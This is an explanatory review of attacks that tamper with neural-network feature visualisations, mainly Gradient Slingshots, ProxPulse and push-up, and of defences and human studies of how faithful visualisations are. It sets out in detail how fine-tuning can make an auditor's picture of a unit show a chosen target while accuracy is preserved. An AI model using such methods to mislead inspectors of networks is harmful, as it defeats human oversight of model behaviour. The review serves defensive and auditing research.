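At a weight of 0.001, the digit network's accuracy fell to 19.39%, but its picture was closer to the cross than at the standard setting, with an LPIPS of 0.04. VGG-9 fell to 9.50%, no better than guessing among ten classes, yet its picture was still more like the word "FAKE" than the original visualisation was (0.14 against 0.25). In the ruined versions of ResNet-50, by contrast, LPIPS was worse than before steering. Results for ResNet-18 were mixed. One ruined version, with an accuracy of 0.8%, had an LPIPS of 0.63, slightly worse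 than the original 0.59, but another reached 0.50. The two small networks seem to copy, while ResNet-50 seems to reuse, though the random transformations could account for part of the difference here too.

If this explanation is right, an attacker can probably make a large classifier produce a recognisable version of most everyday subjects, because it has learned many features. The attacker is unlikely to get it to reproduce a specific photograph or a page of text. A recognisable version is enough to mislead an auditor, who wants to know what the unit responds to and has never seen the target.

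### Which targets work best?

If the reuse hypothesis is right, some targets should be easier than others. Bareeva and colleagues steered the "gondola" unit of the ResNet-18 towards a range of images, with all other settings unchanged. The main comparison had ten targets: a plain grey image, a plain pink one, a sketch of a dog, two photographs from the network's training data (a tiger and a nail), and five photographs from outside that data.

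The grey image, the pink image and the sketch gave the poorest results. Grey is a special case because it leaves no tunnel between the start and the target. The other two are unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Among real photographs, results did not differ substantially between images the network had trained on and images it had not. An attacker can therefore use pictures from outside the training data, and the method does not seem to depend on the network having memorised the target.

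The best result came from a photograph of a bird on water. The researchers point out that the bird's outline resembles a gondola, and suggest that the unit already responded to much of what the target contained. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one image, and they proposed it after seeing the result. A stronger test would rank many targets beforehand by how much they activate the unit, then check whether the ranking predicts how closely each visualisation resembles its target. Several other targets, including the tiger and the nail, produced the fine, repetitive patterns common in feature visualisations.

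Results on VGG-9 suggest the same. It has the same design as network A at width ×64 in the experiment on size, and at a preservation weight of 0.01 both lost between 4 and 5 points of accuracy. Visualisations came within an LPIPS of 0.03 of the goldfish photograph, but only within 0.15 of the word "FAKE". The training settings also differed, so the gap may not be due to the target alone. Lettering is still plausibly a hard target, because CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, and training on it does little to teach a network the shapes of letters.

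### ProxPulse on the same unit

Bareeva and colleagues compared their method with ProxPulse, the fine-tuning attack of Nanfack and colleagues, by applying ProxPulse to the same "wolf spider" unit with the same Dalmatian target image. They ran it with its published settings and again with a much smaller weight on the manipulation loss.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Similarity to "dalmatian" | Similarity to "wolf spider" | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS to target |
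|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| ProxPulse, preservation weight 0.9 | 58.51% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| ProxPulse, preservation weight 0.99999 | 69.03% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

With its published settings, ProxPulse lowered accuracy by 17.6 points and left the picture as spider-like as before. The other version removed the spider but did not produce a Dalmatian, and its LPIPS of 1.06 means that the picture had moved further from the target. Gradient Slingshots was better on every measure except AUROC, where the methods tied at 1.00, although the paper states that it was better on all of them. Because of the tie, this experiment doesn't confirm the researchers' suspicion that ProxPulse changes what a unit detects.

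These losses are larger than those of Nanfack and colleagues, who lost less than one point of accuracy on every network they tried. But they used ProxPulse for a different task. They attacked all the channels of a hidden layer and measured how similar the layer's pictures became, rather than how close any picture came to a target. Their ResNet-50 also started from different weights, with an accuracy of 80.3% instead of 76.13%.

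The position of the unit probably matters most. Later layers can compensate for a change in a hidden channel, but no layers follow an output unit. Its activation is the score for "wolf spider", and ProxPulse is meant to push this score far above its normal range for images near the target. If the increase spreads to other photographs, the network will classify too many of them as wolf spiders. This would not lower the AUROC as long as real wolf spiders still scored highest.

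Something besides the balance of the two losses must also have damaged the network. With a preservation weight of 0.99999, the objective is almost entirely to preserve the network's outputs, yet accuracy fell by 7 points. The size of the training steps may be the cause. The learning rate that Nanfack and colleagues published is a hundred times the one that Bareeva and colleagues used for Gradient Slingshots on this network. Bareeva and colleagues had also tried more than a dozen preservation weights for Gradient Slingshots on this unit, but only two for ProxPulse.

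The comparison therefore shows that ProxPulse, with settings chosen for hidden layers, does not steer an output unit towards a particular image. A version tuned for that task might still succeed. The reverse experiment, applying Gradient Slingshots to every channel of a hidden layer, would be equally useful, but neither group reports it.

### Newer ways of making the picture

All the results so far concern the kind of visualisation the attacker prepared for, but an auditor might choose another. One newer option is MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), which also builds the image from waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO keeps the magnitudes constant and optimises only the phases, so that the image stays similar to natural ones (*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, 2025).

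Bareeva and colleagues applied MACO to the transformer whose "broccoli" unit they had steered towards sea lions, without changing the network further. Across 100 runs, the pictures still matched the description of the sea lions better than the description of broccoli, and they looked like tiled versions of the target. The researchers attribute the tiling to MACO's recommended transformations, which zoom in on 20% to 25% of the image at each step, so each small region has to excite the unit by itself.

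This result is more surprising than the paper suggests. Gradient Slingshots prepares a route that starts near plain grey, where all the waves have almost no strength, and gradually strengthens them until they match the target. MACO keeps the strengths fixed, so the optimiser can't start near grey or follow that route. The steering worked anyway, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the unit's response far beyond the tunnel. Switching methods may therefore protect an auditor less than the theory implies.

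The evidence comes from only one unit of one transformer, and the researchers call it preliminary. They did not run MACO on any of the convolutional networks, where the altered region might be narrower. They also say that they have not tested every visualisation technique, and VITAL is one they left out. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that existing methods often produce unrecognisable pictures full of repetitive patterns, and they create theirs by matching distributions instead. If these pictures depend less on following the gradient of one unit's activation, a misleading gradient might affect them less. No one appears to have tried VITAL on a steered network, and no independent group seems to have repeated the Gradient Slingshots measurements by late 2026, although the code is public.

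## How can a steered visualisation be noticed?

Anyone who knows an output unit's class can check whether the visualisation matches it. For example, the unit that scores "wolf spider" should not produce a picture of a Dalmatian. The classifier experiments with Gradient Slingshots all steered output units, so they show that the technique works but not that it would fool a careful auditor.

Hidden units are unlabelled, so people visualise them to find out what they detect. Bareeva and colleagues used steering to hide a planted labelling fault from an inspection that relied on visualisations alone. Inspecting the architecture reveals added units but not fine-tuning, so an auditor needs other evidence.

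### Comparing the picture with photographs

Bareeva and colleagues propose comparing a unit's synthetic visualisation with the natural images that activate it most. Their fine-tuning mostly preserves the unit's responses to photographs, so these images should still show what the unit detects, while the visualisation shows the target. If the visualisation shows a penguin and the top photographs show rifles, the auditor should investigate. The check requires only the network and a collection of photographs. No newer defence designed for steered visualisations seems to have appeared by late 2026.

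To find out how well the top natural images survive steering, the researchers compared a unit's 100 strongest images before and after it. They used the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of images that two sets share by the number of different images in the two sets together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two sets of 100 images share k images, they contain 200 − k different images in total, so J = k / (200 − k). Sharing half the images gives only 50/150, or 0.33. The last column below gives the number of shared images for each reported value.

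| Steered unit | Version of the method | Jaccard | Images shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero", digit network | early | 0.55 | about 71 |
| "Cat", CIFAR-10 network | early | 0.30 | about 46 |
| "Wolf spider", ResNet-50 | final | 0.56 | about 72 |
| Rifle feature, CLIP | final | 0.84 | about 91 |

Two random sets of 100 from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would share 0.2 images on average, so steering clearly preserved much of each unit's ranking. But the measure only counts the images that stay in the top 100, without comparing the subjects of those that leave and those that replace them. The "cat" unit has the lowest value, yet the CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 cats, so the unit could exchange most of its top 100 images and still show only cats. ImageNet's validation set has 50 wolf spiders, so at least half of the wolf spider unit's top 100 showed other things even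 before steering. The 28 photographs that dropped out may all have been among these.

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are the least reliable evidence of what it detects. After steering, the top photograph for the "wolf spider" unit was a Dalmatian, so an auditor who looked only at that photograph would think it confirmed the steered visualisation. This may be because the manipulation loss used on ResNet-50 sets the slope of the unit's activation around the target but not its height. Only the preservation loss then discourages the unit from responding more strongly to Dalmatians than to spiders. In some settings, most of the top nine photographs changed. Bareeva and colleagues found that sampling more widely among the strongly activating images often recovers the original concept.

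An auditor usually can't calculate the Jaccard value or Kendall's τ, because both require the original network. If the original is available, these measures are useful, since ordinary fine-tuning changes a unit's top images very little. But an auditor with the original can also compare the two sets of weights. Any difference shows that someone has changed the network, though not why. Checking for a mismatch between a unit's picture and its photographs is more practical, because it requires only the altered network.

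### When the photographs mislead too

A mismatch between the synthetic picture and the top photographs doesn't show which of them is false. When push-up made goldfish the top photographs for a cat-like channel in AlexNet, the synthetic picture was closer to the channel's original function, whereas after Gradient Slingshots the photographs are closer to it.

| Method | Synthetic visualisation | Top natural images | Do they disagree? |
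|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit, silent units | changed | unchanged | yes |
| Push-up | nearly unchanged | changed | yes |
| Gradient Slingshots | changed | partly changed | usually |
| ProxPulse | changed | changed | not necessarily |

In 2024, Nanfack and colleagues listed Gradient Slingshots as a method that affects only synthetic visualisations. The later overlap figures show that it also changes some of the top photographs.

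Agreement between the two views is weak evidence that a network is unaltered, because ProxPulse can change both at once. It is also not hard to change which natural images activate a unit most. Nanfack and colleagues report similar findings for AlexNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Bareeva and colleagues themselves called the comparison unreliable for this reason in an early version of their paper. No one seems to have tested whether an attacker could combine Gradient Slingshots with an attack that changes the same unit's top photographs.

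Looking at more photographs helps here too. In one channel that Nanfack and colleagues attacked with push-up, a peacock remained among the top six images, alongside five goldfish. The channel's τ was 0.619, so about 81% of image pairs kept their order. Much of the original behaviour remained, but an auditor would have to look at images beyond the goldfish to see it.

An auditor who visualised a whole layer attacked with ProxPulse would also notice that the pictures were nearly identical, and wouldn't need photographs to see this. Steering a single unit doesn't produce this repetition across the layer.

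The comparison also depends on what the auditor's photographs contain. If the collection had no rifles, the top images for a rifle feature would show whatever came closest, perhaps tools or tripods. A backdoor trigger that only the attacker knows would probably not appear in any photograph. A unit that nobody has steered can also fail the test, as with the GoogLeNet unit whose visualisation suggested dogs' heads while its top photographs suggested fur, so a mismatch is a reason to look further but does not prove steering.

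### Pruning the network

Another check removes the weights that matter little to a unit and then visualises the unit again. The part of the network that remains is called the unit's circuit. Nanfack and colleagues found circuits by giving each kernel, a small grid of weights that connects one channel to another, the score

(1/n) Σ |wᵢ · ∂f/∂wᵢ|

where f is the unit's activation and the sum covers the kernel's n weights. The derivative gives the rate at which the activation changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the activation would change if the weight were zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the sum if the derivative is 2, but only 0.005 if the derivative is 0.01. The method calculates these scores on photographs and keeps the highest-scoring kernels. The share it keeps is called the sparsity, somewhat confusingly, so a sparsity of 1 means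 the whole network and 0.3 means that 30% of the weights remain.

The researchers applied this to AlexNet after ProxPulse had changed the pictures of its conv5 layer. In the full network, channel 37 showed the planted pattern. At a sparsity of 0.3, the pattern had almost disappeared and the picture again looked as it had before the attack. In a conv4 channel, the planted pattern also faded as more weights were removed.

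This probably works because the scores come from photographs. Pruning keeps the weights that the channel needs to respond to photographs, while the planted pattern seems to depend partly on weights that contribute little to that response. The attack also left most of the circuit in place. In a diagram of the four most important channels per layer, at least two of the four in each layer before conv5 stayed the same after the attack.

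An auditor can run this check without the original network by comparing pictures from the full and pruned versions. However, the published evidence that the old picture returns is a few examples judged by eye. The researchers also found that pruned circuits reproduced the full channel's activations well mainly when more than half of the weights remained. At 0.3, pruning may change what the channel responds to, so an unaltered channel's picture might change too. An auditor would need to know how often that happens to interpret the result.

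In conv4, the ranking of kernels by importance stayed similar after the attack, and Nanfack and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack had little effect on circuits. Yet the average conv4 channel now ranked most pairs of images in the opposite order, so a channel's behaviour can change even when its circuit looks stable. The importance score may miss this change because it uses an absolute value. If a weight that used to raise the activation now lowers it by the same amount, its score doesn't change.

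Nanfack and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can change the results of circuit analyses, so an attacker who expects this check may be able to defeat it.

A related technique prunes the network separately for each photograph. *SPADE* (2023) introduces it as a way to make trained networks easier to interpret, and combines it with feature visualisation and saliency maps. In a user study with known correct answers, participants identified the image areas that had influenced the network's output 69.8% of the time with the technique and 56.7% without it. The fastest version takes about three seconds per photograph on a ResNet-50, so an auditor could use it often. Pruning for a photograph of a spider might remove weights that only the false picture needs, but the study did not test whether pruning exposes steering.

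### Changing how the picture is made

Steering assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the auditor will make the picture, so the auditor can try a different procedure. In an early version of their paper, Bareeva and colleagues tested three changes to plain gradient ascent: clipping the gradient, applying random transformations and using the Adam optimiser. They made 100 pictures with each procedure and measured their average LPIPS distance to the target and to the original unit's pictures. If a defence works, its pictures should be farther from the target and closer to the original unit's pictures.

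| Change to the procedure | "Zero": distance to target | "Zero": distance to original | "Cat": distance to target | "Cat": distance to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Random transformations | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Random transformations alone worked well for the "cat" unit. For the "zero" unit, every change moved the picture away from the target, but only Adam brought it closer to the original, and only slightly. The auditor would not have recovered the true picture, but the result is still useful because a picture that changes completely with the optimiser's settings is not good evidence of what the unit detects.

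Bareeva and colleagues call the common combination of all three changes ineffective. That is a little too harsh for the "cat" unit, where the combination more than doubled the distance to the target, although the picture remained far from the original. An auditor should therefore make several pictures with different settings instead of relying on the procedure that seems most thorough.

These tests used the early method. The final method produced target-like pictures on larger networks even with all three changes in place, but the researchers chose the transformations for those experiments by trying various recipes. On the ResNets they rotated the image by up to 20 degrees and scaled it by a factor between 0.75 and 1.025. On the transformers they also added noise and zoomed in on 50% to 75% of the image. An attacker can't choose the auditor's recipe, so these results don't show how often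 steering would work against a recipe the attacker hadn't tried. The best available evidence on that is the MACO test, in which steering still worked on one transformer unit.

Changing the starting point is a plausible defence against Gradient Slingshots, but no one seems to have tested it. If the auditor starts from a photograph of a street instead of noise, the ascent begins outside the tunnel, where a unit altered exactly as intended still has its original gradient. But the MACO result suggests that the altered region may be wider than the tunnel, and starting from a photograph does not expose silent units.

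Changing the coordinates could also take the optimiser out of the tunnel. In the two-dimensional example, the tunnel extends 4 to either side of the direct line from (15, −20) to (20, −10). Suppose the auditor measured horizontal distance in units ten times as large. The slope per unit would be ten times steeper and each unit ten times longer, so the optimiser would move a hundred times as fast horizontally. With small steps, it would first move almost straight right and pass about 4.2 from the direct line, just outside the tunnel. The original activation applies there, so the optimiser might not reach the target.

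Switching between pixels and wave strengths rescales an image's coordinates in a similar way. But the peak at the target does not move, so the optimiser could still reach it if the altered region is wider than planned. This defence also appears to be untested.

### Looking at the ascent itself

The theory of Gradient Slingshots suggests two further checks, neither of which seems to have been tried. One is to look at the gradient at plain grey, the usual starting point, where q = 0. The ideal gradient there is

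∇f(0) = γ(q_t − 0) = γq_t

which is a scaled copy of the target. An auditor could calculate this one gradient and display it as an image. An ordinary network should give something close to noise, while a perfectly steered one would show the target before the ascent had even begun. The early test on a wide ResNet-50, where a noisy version of the target appeared after one step, suggests that the idea could work in practice. It would probably be less clear on networks that can't store the target in detail.

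The length of the gradient is a less promising sign. The early method made the gradient near the starting point unusually long, but in the final version Bareeva and colleagues choose γ to keep its length there roughly unchanged. An auditor therefore has to look at the gradient's direction.

The other check is to compare how strongly the finished picture and ordinary photographs activate the unit. Normally the picture activates it more, but Gradient Slingshots can lead the optimiser to a lower peak. For the transformer's "broccoli" unit, the researchers set the intended height of the peak to 1. If the scores of the other 999 classes were all near 0, the unit would need a score of about ln 999, or 6.9, to give broccoli a probability of one half. Photographs of broccoli therefore probably activate the unit far above 1. If the trained peak is close to 1, an auditor would see that the picture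 activates the unit less than ordinary photographs do. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a higher peak, though that might be harder to create without disturbing the unit's response to photographs.

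## Do the visualisations of ordinary networks mislead too?

Steering exploits the difference between how a network responds to optimised images and to photographs. That difference may exist in any network, so a visualisation could mislead people even if nobody has tampered with the network. Researchers have investigated this by tracing how an ordinary network processes its own visualisations, and by testing whether the visualisations help people predict what a unit will do.

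### Feeding the picture back

Geirhos and colleagues based their test on the fooling circuit, in which photographs and synthetic images take different paths to the same unit. If a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, from the first layer to the "cat" output. They tested output units of an unaltered Inception-V1 because each output unit's class is known.

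For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Let r_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and r_vis the average between a visualisation and photographs of its class. The score for the layer is

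(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.40, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.30, and a cat visualisation and a cat photograph at 0.32, the score is 0.2.

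The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the researchers estimated that comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years, so they calculated only a sample of the correlations. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. In those layers, a cat visualisation was about as similar to cat photographs as a picture of a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

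The late rise is weak evidence for the visualisations. The optimiser can raise the output unit's activation only through the layers just before it, so we should expect some agreement in those layers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers can come from different paths.

### What a low score means

People can recognise a cat in a pencil drawing even though its colours and textures differ from those of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences in early layers. They expected more agreement in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, but did not find it in many of them.

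A reviewer asked whether the scores were low only because visualisations are unlike the training data. The researchers recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, the two less familiar collections they had used to test their altered networks. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more alike than visualisations and ImageNet photographs were. Unfamiliar subjects are therefore not enough to explain the low scores, but the visualisations' unphotographic appearance might be, because the test used only photographs. The researchers leave open the possibility that visualisations are further from the training data than either collection.

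The test is also sensitive to where features appear in the image, which the paper does not discuss. The correlation compares values position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). Photographs often have their subject near the centre, while a visualisation may repeat a cat's eyes all over the image. The two could excite the same channels in different places and so have a low correlation. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much this matters.

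Scores for single layers are less reliable than the overall pattern. In some layers, photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes. The researchers dropped layers where the gap between these two similarities was below 0.01, but if the gap is just above that, an error of 0.005 in r_vis would move the score by almost half the scale. They smoothed the curve over seven layers to reduce this noise.

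Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the test, yet it would suggest that the unit detects cows. "Necessary" may be too strong if the purpose is only to name what a unit detects, since a pencil drawing of it might fail the test too. The result is good evidence against the claim that visualisations show how a network processes photographs. Finding out whether they also give people the wrong idea of a unit would require experiments with people.

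### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two photographs, one that strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1 and one that activates it very weakly. Participants had to choose the strongly activating one. They also saw reference images, either synthetic visualisations or photographs, of which nine activate the channel most and nine activate it least. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

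In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and on average 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% and 91% with the same arrangement of images. The advantage of photographs is consistent, but its size is uncertain. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

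Photographs may have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images, which is a good answer for an audit. They also made the task as easy as they could by using photographs from the two extremes, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different processing paths might explain why visualisations help less. That is possible, but they measured the paths for output units, while the participants judged channels in the middle of the network.

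Visualisations might still be better than photographs at showing what causes a unit to respond, as Olah and colleagues had argued. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show the rest of the face too, whereas an optimised image might show only the eyes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) with 323 crowd workers and two experts, the paper's first two authors. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

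| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Five natural and four synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. Participants could do fairly well with no reference images, probably because covering the main object often lowers a unit's activation. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63% accuracy. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, since a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of the image that matters. But if visualisations isolated causes much better than photographs do, one would expect them to help at least a little more.

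How much a visualisation helps thus depends heavily on the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, synthetic images helped by roughly 30 percentage points when participants compared two very different photographs, but by only 7 when they had to find the part of a photograph that mattered.

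### Newer networks and harder questions

Both experiments used Inception-V1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task in a much larger experiment, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images.

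Accuracy with natural reference images was around 80%, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. Feature visualisations helped less than natural images for every network. Adversarial training made the visualisations of a ResNet-50 significantly more useful, but natural images were still far more helpful.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Instead of the most extreme photographs, they used ones around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and correspondingly weak ones. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. It also fell sharply with natural images, so the problem is not peculiar to visualisations. People seem to learn little about a unit's responses to less extreme photographs from the images that activate it most, whether synthetic or natural.

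This matters more for an auditor than the average scores do, because a unit contributes to the network's decisions whenever it is active, not only on the few photographs that activate it most. If a picture of the unit doesn't help people predict its response to other photographs, they can't learn much from the picture about most of what the unit does.

The 2023 paper estimates that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units of Inception-V1 in this way would cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces a score that a computer can calculate for every unit. The score correlates well with the earlier human results and, according to the work's web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reproduces their ranking of the networks. An auditor can use such a score to identify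 the units that people would find hard to interpret, and be most careful with those.

### The case for visualisations in exploration

Olah and colleagues, who advocate feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They saw it as one tool to combine with others, and they showed visualisations beside photographs from the dataset. Their example of a unit that responds to dog fur supports this advice, because its single visualisation had suggested that it responded to dogs' heads.

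The experiments support a modest version of their case. In the easiest task, synthetic images raised people's accuracy from near chance to 82%, so the images must be related to the units. The experiments give less support to the idea that the two kinds of image complement each other. In the occlusion experiment, participants who saw both did no better than those who saw only one. But they had only a few seconds to answer a fixed question, whereas a researcher can use an image to decide what to look at next.

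Geirhos and colleagues call visualisations a useful tool and recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation. In exploration, a researcher who sees a picture full of fur might guess that the unit detects fur. The researcher then tests the guess on photographs of furry and smooth objects, including furry things that aren't animals, and drops it if the activations don't fit. A misleading picture wastes some time but does not decide the result. In confirmation, the researcher already suspects that the unit detects fur and treats the picture as proof, so if the picture is misleading, nothing would reveal the mistake.

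They also advise always combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset images, though they note that tampering can defeat this combination too.

### Would more natural pictures be more faithful?

If visualisations mislead because they are unlike photographs, making them more natural might help. Görgün and colleagues do this in VITAL by matching the activations of real images instead of maximising one unit's activation. Suppose a channel in an early layer responds to eyes. It is strongly active at two positions in photographs of dogs, but might be active at twenty in a conventional visualisation covered with eyes. VITAL sorts the channel's activations by strength in the real and synthetic images, then changes the synthetic image until the two lists match. This discourages extra eyes without fixing where the two eyes go.

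VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. For ResNet-50, CLIP identified the right class for 66.6% of them, compared with 12.9% for MACO, 6.7% for the standard Fourier method and 69.1% for photographs. In a study where 58 participants described pictures in their own words, their descriptions were also closer to the true class with VITAL.

Surprisingly, ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% of the standard visualisations, made with the older methods, to the class whose output unit the optimiser had maximised. This can happen because raising the score for one class can raise another class's score even more. The percentage depends on the settings, since the optimiser worked on enlarged crops of the image and the network then classified the whole image. Still, an image that the network assigns to another class is poor evidence of how it recognises the intended one.

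A recognisable visualisation can still be unfaithful to the unit. For an output unit, VITAL normally uses 50 random photographs of the class as its reference and matches activations only in the layers before the output, so the unit's own activation is not part of the objective. If someone changed only the weights of the "wolf spider" unit, VITAL would produce the same spider. For a hidden unit, VITAL uses the image patches that activate the unit most as its reference and gives more weight to the activations that contribute to the unit's response. The picture then depends on the unit, but an attack that changed the unit's top natural images would probably change the picture as well.

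Görgün and colleagues do not cite the similarity test and do not appear to have run it. A good score would be less impressive for VITAL than for an ordinary visualisation, because VITAL directly optimises something close to what the test measures.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that its developers did put to the test. It begins with a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit. If x₀ is the photograph, g(x) the activations of a chosen layer, and λ a positive number, the method maximises

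f(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

The second term keeps the network's representations of the new image and the photograph close, rather than their pixels. Representations from early layers worked best. As in ordinary visualisation, the optimiser transforms the image at random, but it also applies the same transformation to the photograph so that the two remain comparable.

The resulting images passed. On average, their activations were closer to those of natural images of the class than the natural images' activations were to one another, while the network again processed conventional visualisations differently. This would give a score above 1 on the scale of Geirhos and colleagues, who treat 1 as the best achievable score. A higher score is possible because photographs also differ in ways unrelated to their class. Suppose that the activations for each cat photograph consist of a shared cat pattern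 and an equally strong individual part. Two photographs then correlate at 0.50. An image with a shared pattern three times as strong and an individual part of the same strength would correlate with each photograph at 0.67.

Part of this success comes from the design, because an image that starts as a photograph and must stay near it in an early layer will follow a similar path. When λ was 0, the images moved away from that path and became more like ordinary visualisations.

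The method can also mislead in a way that the test does not detect. When the researchers exaggerated the "school bus" unit's response to a photograph of an iguana, features of a school bus appeared in the image, although the original photograph strongly inhibited that unit. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. To prevent this, the researchers added a mask that shows changes only where the original photograph already contributed to the unit's activation. They set the mask's strength by comparing many photographs, so that an image without the feature can stay entirely covered.

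## What can a unit's strongest input tell us about the unit?

Better optimisation or more natural pictures might correct some faults of today's visualisations. But Geirhos and colleagues proved that no visualisation method that looks for the input that activates a unit most can be a reliable guide to the unit, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. This is because one can infer very little about a function's values elsewhere from the location and height of its highest point.

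This is also why steering is possible. If someone adds a narrow spike to a unit's activation around one image, and the spike is taller than every existing peak, that image becomes the unit's strongest input while the activation stays the same everywhere else. The tunnel that Bareeva and colleagues train into a network is a practical version of this spike.

### A perfect visualisation

In the theory, an image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that gives every image an activation, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The visualisation method returns four items:

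Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the inputs that activate the unit least and most, with their activations. The assumption that gradient ascent finds the highest peak is optimistic, because in practice it may stop at a lower one.

An auditor uses the four items to predict the unit's activation on other images. Any rule for doing so is a decoder, D, whether it is a formula or a person's judgement. Not everyone would equate understanding a unit with predicting it, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets a similar goal for most explanations of units: a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. The decoder's error is its largest mistake on any image:

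‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ = max over x of |f(x) − predicted activation at x|

One decoder ignores both pictures and always predicts the midpoint of the range, m = (f_min + f_max)/2. By Proposition 1, it is never wrong by more than half the range. The proof takes two lines. Since f(x) lies between f_min and f_max,

f(x) − m ≤ f_max − m = (f_max − f_min)/2

m − f(x) ≤ m − f_min = (f_max − f_min)/2

If a unit's activations range from 0.2 to 0.8, a guess of 0.5 is off by at most 0.3. The pictures are useful only if they allow a better prediction than this.

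### Two units with one visualisation

Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x, and two units both respond more strongly as x increases. One unit's response rises in a straight line to only 0.01 at x = 0.99, then rises steeply to 1. The other unit's response reaches 0.99 at x = 0.01 and rises slowly after that.

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-rising unit | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |
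| Early-rising unit | 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation. A decoder therefore has to make the same prediction for both at x = 0.5, where their true values are 0.99 apart. If it predicts 0.005, it is correct for the late-rising unit but off by 0.99 for the early-rising one. If it predicts 0.5, it is off by 0.495 for both, and any other prediction would be further off for one of them.

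Theorem 1 extends this to whole classes of functions. Let G be the class of all functions, of neural networks, of trained neural networks, of piecewise affine functions (those made of flat or sloping straight pieces) or of monotonic functions. For every f in G and every decoder D, there is an f′ in G such that

Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and ‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

Whichever unit the auditor visualises, and however they interpret the result, some unit of the same class has the same visualisation, and on at least one image the auditor's prediction for that unit is no more accurate than the midpoint guess is guaranteed to be.

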